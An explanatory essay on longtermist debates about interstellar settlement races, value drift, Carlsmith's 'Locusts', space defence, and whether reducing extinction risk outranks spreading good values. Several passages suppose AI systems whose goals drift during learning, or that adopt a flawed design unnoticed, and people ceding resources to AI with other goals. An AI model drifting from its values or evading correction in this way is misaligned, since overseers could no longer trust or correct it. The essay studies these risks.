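So much duplication might also put a civilization at a competitive disadvantage. Finnveden thought it would take few resources if only a few crucial files needed it. In Shulman's example, 25 copies of the payload would put the Eudaimonians three months behind after 10 billion light-years. If arrival times varied by a year, the Locusts would then reach 57% of the galaxies first, instead of 50.3%. Finnveden's scheme also needs electricity and replacement hardware, which a tiny probe might lack while coasting between galaxies.

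Machines can wear out even if their software never changes. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) models probes that lose 5% of their function each time they copy themselves and can't reproduce once they fall to 10%. They fail after 45 generations, about 225 light-years from home. Kowald grants that engineers could prevent this, but doubts that beings with limited lifespans would devote resources to the extra precision. A civilization racing for the whole universe would have strong reason to do so. At the same rate of loss, probes that fly directly to other galaxies would still have 86% of their function after three generations. This decay would stop Locusts as readily as Eudaimonians.

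An AI can change its goals as it learns, even if it is copied accurately. Finnveden and colleagues propose keeping the original AI in storage and restarting it to judge difficult decisions. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. Working systems would be reset and tested often. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) builds on this proposal and compares it to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

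A stored mind could be a much heavier payload than Shulman imagined. If it doubled the three grams of data in the 30-gram replicator, a probe that would otherwise travel at 99% of light speed would fall nearly 20 million light-years behind over a distance of 10 billion. Shulman's alternative, sending orders later, avoids most of this weight. Forethought describes how the first machines to arrive might build radio telescopes and receive further instructions from home.

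Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, though they can't rule out every source of drift. But much of their argument concerns an institution with no serious rivals, which could use slow, inefficient safeguards and even halt research that might change its values. Eudaimonians in a race would be less free to do this. Their probes would at least need to make few moral judgments before arriving, but the danger may be greater afterwards, when settlers have to decide what happiness requires. In the EA Forum discussion, one commenter imagined that flawed reasoning might lead an AI to adopt a supposedly better design for producing happiness, and that nobody could notice because everyone shared the flaw. Finnveden broadly agreed that this was a problem, but thought a civilization that checked its thinking carefully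 would probably succeed.

Hanson remains more worried about value drift. According to a summary in the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, he thinks values could change even if AI is as well aligned as humans are, and fears that preventing this might mean not settling other stars for a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues think a civilization could settle other stars and keep its values stable, even when colonies are too far apart to communicate. Each expedition would carry the same values and a procedure for resolving disagreements about how to apply them if two branches later met.

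## Whose values would expand, and what that means for existential risk

Even if the Eudaimonians' probes preserve their instructions for billions of years, settlers still have to keep control of the star systems they reach. Someone must also have wanted to send such probes.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts by doing what the Locusts do until the race is over. Paul Christiano named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about AI systems whose goals differ from people's. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for any purpose they choose. If this holds, people who control 99% of the world's resources can act as 99 groups,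 each matching an AI that controls the other 1%, and expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected to Christiano's argument that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals do would suffer only a one-time loss. Dai replied that this loss could still include most of the universe. He also thought that an AI that defers to its users would inherit their mistakes, including their failure to understand strategies too subtle for them to copy. Christiano answered that users could give a broad instruction, such as to gain influence and leave them in control of it. But he worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. These objections bear on whether anyone like the Eudaimonians would be in a position to launch probes, and hardly affect probes already in flight.

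In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He distinguished races that every side would rather avoid from races that one side wants for its own sake. If a utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips race across a galaxy, both would rather keep the galaxy whole than burn it, so both gain by agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. But locusts, which like burning for its own sake, would refuse. In his example they burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and anyone who wants to use galaxies can't copy them without destroying what they want to use.

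Sandberg's speed calculations weaken this example. A civilization already travelling at 99.5% of light speed can't go 1% faster however much it burns. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics, and he lists other disadvantages for good agents that don't depend on it. They may refuse to lie or exploit, may have fragile biological humans to protect, and may use resources to prevent value drift when careless rivals don't.

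The Eudaimonians may also take longer to decide what they want, and launching even a few years late could lose them many more galaxies than the weight of the payload would. Shulman suggests that probes could follow instructions sent later, which would avoid most of this loss because the Eudaimonians could launch before deciding.

A listener pointed out that the strategy-stealing assumption fails only against particular rivals. Carlsmith agreed that he was choosing the most awkward opponent he could, and saw some hope in the possibility that a true Locust might never arise. But he also thinks competition pushes ordinary agents in that direction, because those who come to value power for its own sake gain an advantage.

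If agreement can't restrain Locusts, someone has to stop them from arising or growing strong. That could mean banning the creation of minds with such values, or limiting settlement, reproduction and weapons. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The authority that enforced such limits could become totalitarian or stagnate, and its own values could drift. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of this control. If Hanson is right, it would also have to begin before competitive settlement does. A civilization that had restrained itself would also be vulnerable to Locusts from elsewhere, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be none within reach.

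He also doubts that a Locust world would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep getting smarter, and consciousness may come with any mind able to model itself. A world of constant competition might also be more varied than one filled with copies of a single perfect thing. He is less hopeful that it would contain pleasure or kindness to the weak. More generally, he worries that when competition rewards only power, it eventually strips away everything that merely tends to accompany power. He compares the likely result to wild nature, whose value people already disagree about, and thinks the chance of something much worse is high enough that nobody should just let a Locust world happen.

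### Holding a star system

Locusts are less of a threat if settlers need few resources to keep whatever they reach first. Hanson assumed this was the case. Sandberg argues that distance protects defenders, because an attack takes years to arrive and they have time to block it or move out of the way.

A reader objected that defenders might not see the attack coming, since a weapon at almost light speed arrives just behind the light from its own launch. Over 100 light-years, defenders would get about a year's warning of a weapon at 99% of light speed, and less than four days' warning of one at 99.99%. But the attacker sees its target as it was a century ago, and the weapon takes another century to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second in the meantime could be six million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. Attackers might respond with weapons that steer,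 or with many weapons. The largest and most efficient structures around a star may be unable to dodge, so defenders might have to build less efficient ones.

Capturing a system is harder than wrecking it. As Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, an invasion ship needs fuel to brake at its destination, and the attackers must accelerate that fuel at the start. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probe, for example, delivers only a five-hundred-thousandth of its launch mass. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay about a universe that rivals have already finished settling, also favors defense, though its author is not a physicist.

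Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence would dominate, but he is not. If they are wrong, the Eudaimonians would need ever larger arsenals, and they could not negotiate an end to the arms race with rivals who love weapons. A commenter on his talk put the probability of defence dominance at perhaps 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about Locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value in expectation. Asked why, the commenter said that things in space are far away and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, so a system could use a small fraction of its own resources to protect itself against anything but a far larger attack.

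The 20% figure assumes that the Eudaimonians would lose either all of their systems or none. If they would keep half even when attack is easy, the expected loss falls to 10%. The figure also does not seem to include the systems that Locusts reach first, which strong defences would protect just as well as the Eudaimonians'.

The commenter's 80% excludes attacks that would win nobody any resources. One such attack is vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that an advanced civilization could trigger it. If so, a single reckless civilization could ruin all the others, however well they defended themselves. Another commenter warned that if defence were dominant, nobody could fight a just war to stop settlers who began to cause enormous suffering.

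### Choosing the payload

Shulman's arithmetic applies to whatever instructions the probes carry. A gigabyte of instructions for creating misery weighs the same as a gigabyte for creating happiness, so the result depends on who sends the probes and what they want.

One reader of Shulman's 2012 essay doubted that anyone would pay to create happiness that earned them nothing, when probes built only to reproduce ("Locusts") would be easier to make. Shulman answered that sending the first probes would take a huge mobilization, and that Locusts aren't an exciting cause. Probes with a further purpose could offer their backers defence, scientific information or, within the galaxy, resources shipped home.

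The reader replied that self-interested backers might instead want private utopias, which could contain sadism, simulated wildlife or game characters who feel real pain. Shulman expected the trend against cruelty to continue, and suggested that programs could act out pain convincingly while enjoying the performance. He also thought people would pay for happiness when it was cheap, as they buy carbon offsets. The happiness bought by a passionate minority could then outweigh a much larger amount of unpleasant simulation. His answer assumes that descendants of humans are in charge and that the minority is free to buy what it wants.

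The probes themselves might suffer. If running out of energy feels like starving, a race in which most probes fail could cause a lot of misery before any happy lives begin. Shulman thought this would be small compared with the payload, because a probe is mostly engine, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation. By the end of the exchange, the reader conceded that they had perhaps been too pessimistic.

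Siddharth, the commenter who worried about the number of probes, also asked how anyone could program a probe to maximize welfare if welfare has no compact description. Shulman replied that selecting a payload is a separate problem, and that a civilization able to build fast probes should be able to encode whatever it selects. The reply is fair, but it narrows the essay's conclusion to the claim that good values could spread with little extra effort if someone who holds them sends the probes. People still cite the essay to support a broader optimism. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) for a debate on longtermist priorities, the commenter zdgroff cited it as an example of the theoretical case that a surviving civilization's future would be positive, "but not robustly so", and called the historical record ambiguous.

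### Pain and pleasure per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a post of 24 March 2012, Shulman had already compared how much pleasure and pain a given amount of energy could produce. He imagined computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and a counterpart designed for pain. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, the post introduced the word "hedonium" for the pleasure version, and it called the pain version "dolorium". Shulman saw a symmetry between the two, so by default he expected a joule to produce as much pleasure as pain.

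Animals may be a poor guide to how intensely future minds would suffer. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made suffering much more intense than pleasure, but that the same pressure would not apply to designed minds.

Simon Knutsson (2017) replied that the comparison has no clear meaning until someone defines the units. He asked whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what one unit of each would be. A common proposal in philosophy is to count the smallest differences a subject can notice. But building a machine to pile up such differences might seem like cheating, since the machine need not suffer especially severely. Shulman had appealed to the choices agents make and to the number of neurons involved, and Knutsson could not see how either supports the symmetry.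 He added that dolorium might be cheaper or easier to build, even if it used energy no more efficiently once running.

The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that if people are driven mainly by the wish to satisfy needs, perfect contentment may be the best possible experience, in which case no positive experience would match the worst pain.

The answer affects how much suffering a future can contain and still be good. Suppose a joule spent on pain counts *k* times as much as a joule spent on pleasure, either because it produces more or because pain matters more. Good and bad then cancel out when 1/(1 + *k*) of the energy goes to pain. If *k* is 1, that is half. In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) mentions a draft estimate that, given moral uncertainty, bads should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. The future then stops being good once 20% of the energy goes to pain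 if the weight is 4, or about 9% if it is 10.

### Survival against share

All of this bears on Bostrom's conclusion that reducing existential risk comes first. The pieces fit together roughly as a product:

expected value = S × g × u × v

S is the chance that civilization survives to settle space, g is the share of resources that ends up under good values, and u is the fraction of that share left unburned. The term v is the value each remaining unit produces, relative to the best possible use. In the product, everyone else's share has a value of zero, although Carlsmith's Locusts might have some value and a cruel civilization might have negative value.

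Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × g × u × v, and raising the share by one point adds 0.01 × S × u × v. The point of survival is therefore worth less whenever g is smaller than S. The table below uses invented numbers, with u at 90% and v at 50% in both rows.

| Case | S | g | Expected value | Gain from one point of survival | Gain from one point of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
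| Good values are rare | 80% | 20% | 7.2% | 0.09 points | 0.36 points |
| Good values are common | 50% | 90% | 20.25% | 0.405 points | 0.225 points |

Shulman's dispute with Hanson barely affects the comparison between working on survival and working on values. If a race cut the Eudaimonians' share to a hundredth of what it was at launch, surviving would be worth a hundredth as much, and so would improving the values that people hold at launch. If Shulman is right that the race hardly reduces the share, the case for both kinds of work is stronger, mainly relative to work whose benefits end sooner.

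Bostrom's priority is broader than avoiding extinction. A Locust victory would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, so raising g from near zero would count as reducing existential risk.

Work against extinction assumes that the future's expected value is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first tried extrapolating from today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals, and found that the sign depended on how they weighted different species. Weighting by number of neurons gave a positive total, while weighting by the square root of that number gave a negative one. They rely more on an argument about preferences. Our descendants may come to want what we would want after careful reflection, or things we consider neutral, but they are much less likely to want exactly what we consider bad. Powerful people pursuing neutral goals can still do terrible harm as a side effect, as in factory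 farming, so the argument is a reason to think a good future is more likely, but not that it is guaranteed.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to the hope that our descendants could decide against settling space if it looked harmful. Anyone wise enough to refrain would probably have settled it fairly well, and the indifferent or malicious would go anyway. In their model, where the future's value has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option not to settle is worth only 0.07. For pessimists, it matters more that human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Aliens, another species from Earth or an AI beyond human control might settle it instead, and they would probably share fewer of our values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is positive on most consequentialist views and roughly neutral on some.

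Reducing extinction risk can do good without being the best use of effort, because raising the probability of survival may be much harder than raising the share of people who hold one's values by the same amount. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, compared the two for people who want to fill the universe with something most others don't value. He multiplied the probability of survival by the share of people with those values, so a 1% proportional increase in either does the same good. He guessed that an organisation spending millions of dollars would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of people who share its values by 1% to 10%. That would make spreading values 10 to 100 times as effective as reducing extinction risk.

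The advantage shrinks as a view becomes popular. If 50 million of the 500 million people shaping the future already held it, another 50,000 converts would increase its support by only 0.1%. Tomasik later withdrew part of the argument after reading a reply by Christiano. If every group campaigns for its own values, much of the effort cancels out, and all of them might do better by compromising.

MacAskill splits the product into two factors. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, so it covers g, u and v together. As an illustration, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%. Eliminating every risk to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing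 by one percentage point would add as much value as raising Surviving by eight. He adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the futures made possible by reducing extinction risk may be worse than average. He considers tractability the strongest argument against his view, because it is less clear how to raise Flourishing. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

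In an earlier book, he put Flourishing, the expected value of a surviving future, at less than 1% of what it might be. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, reports that he revised this to nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%. At 5%, with survival still at 80%, one point of Flourishing would be worth 16 points of Surviving.

That estimate is hopeful largely because people with different values could trade. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might pool their resources to create beings with both. A minority that cares about digital minds could pay the indifferent majority to treat them well, much as Shulman's minority might buy offsets. Forethought guesses that if one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists will make up about one in ten of those who would always want more resources. The others in that group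 are the hardest to bargain with, because each side wants to use the same galaxies differently. Threats could undo the gains from trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them to extort resources from someone who does, and if bads weigh more than goods, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value.

Readers who expect few others to share their values might conclude that they should seek power for themselves. Forethought calculates that someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would gain only about a millionth of the value of total control. If careful reflection instead leads many people to similar values, and Flourishing is 10%, raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would do as much good as that gain in power.
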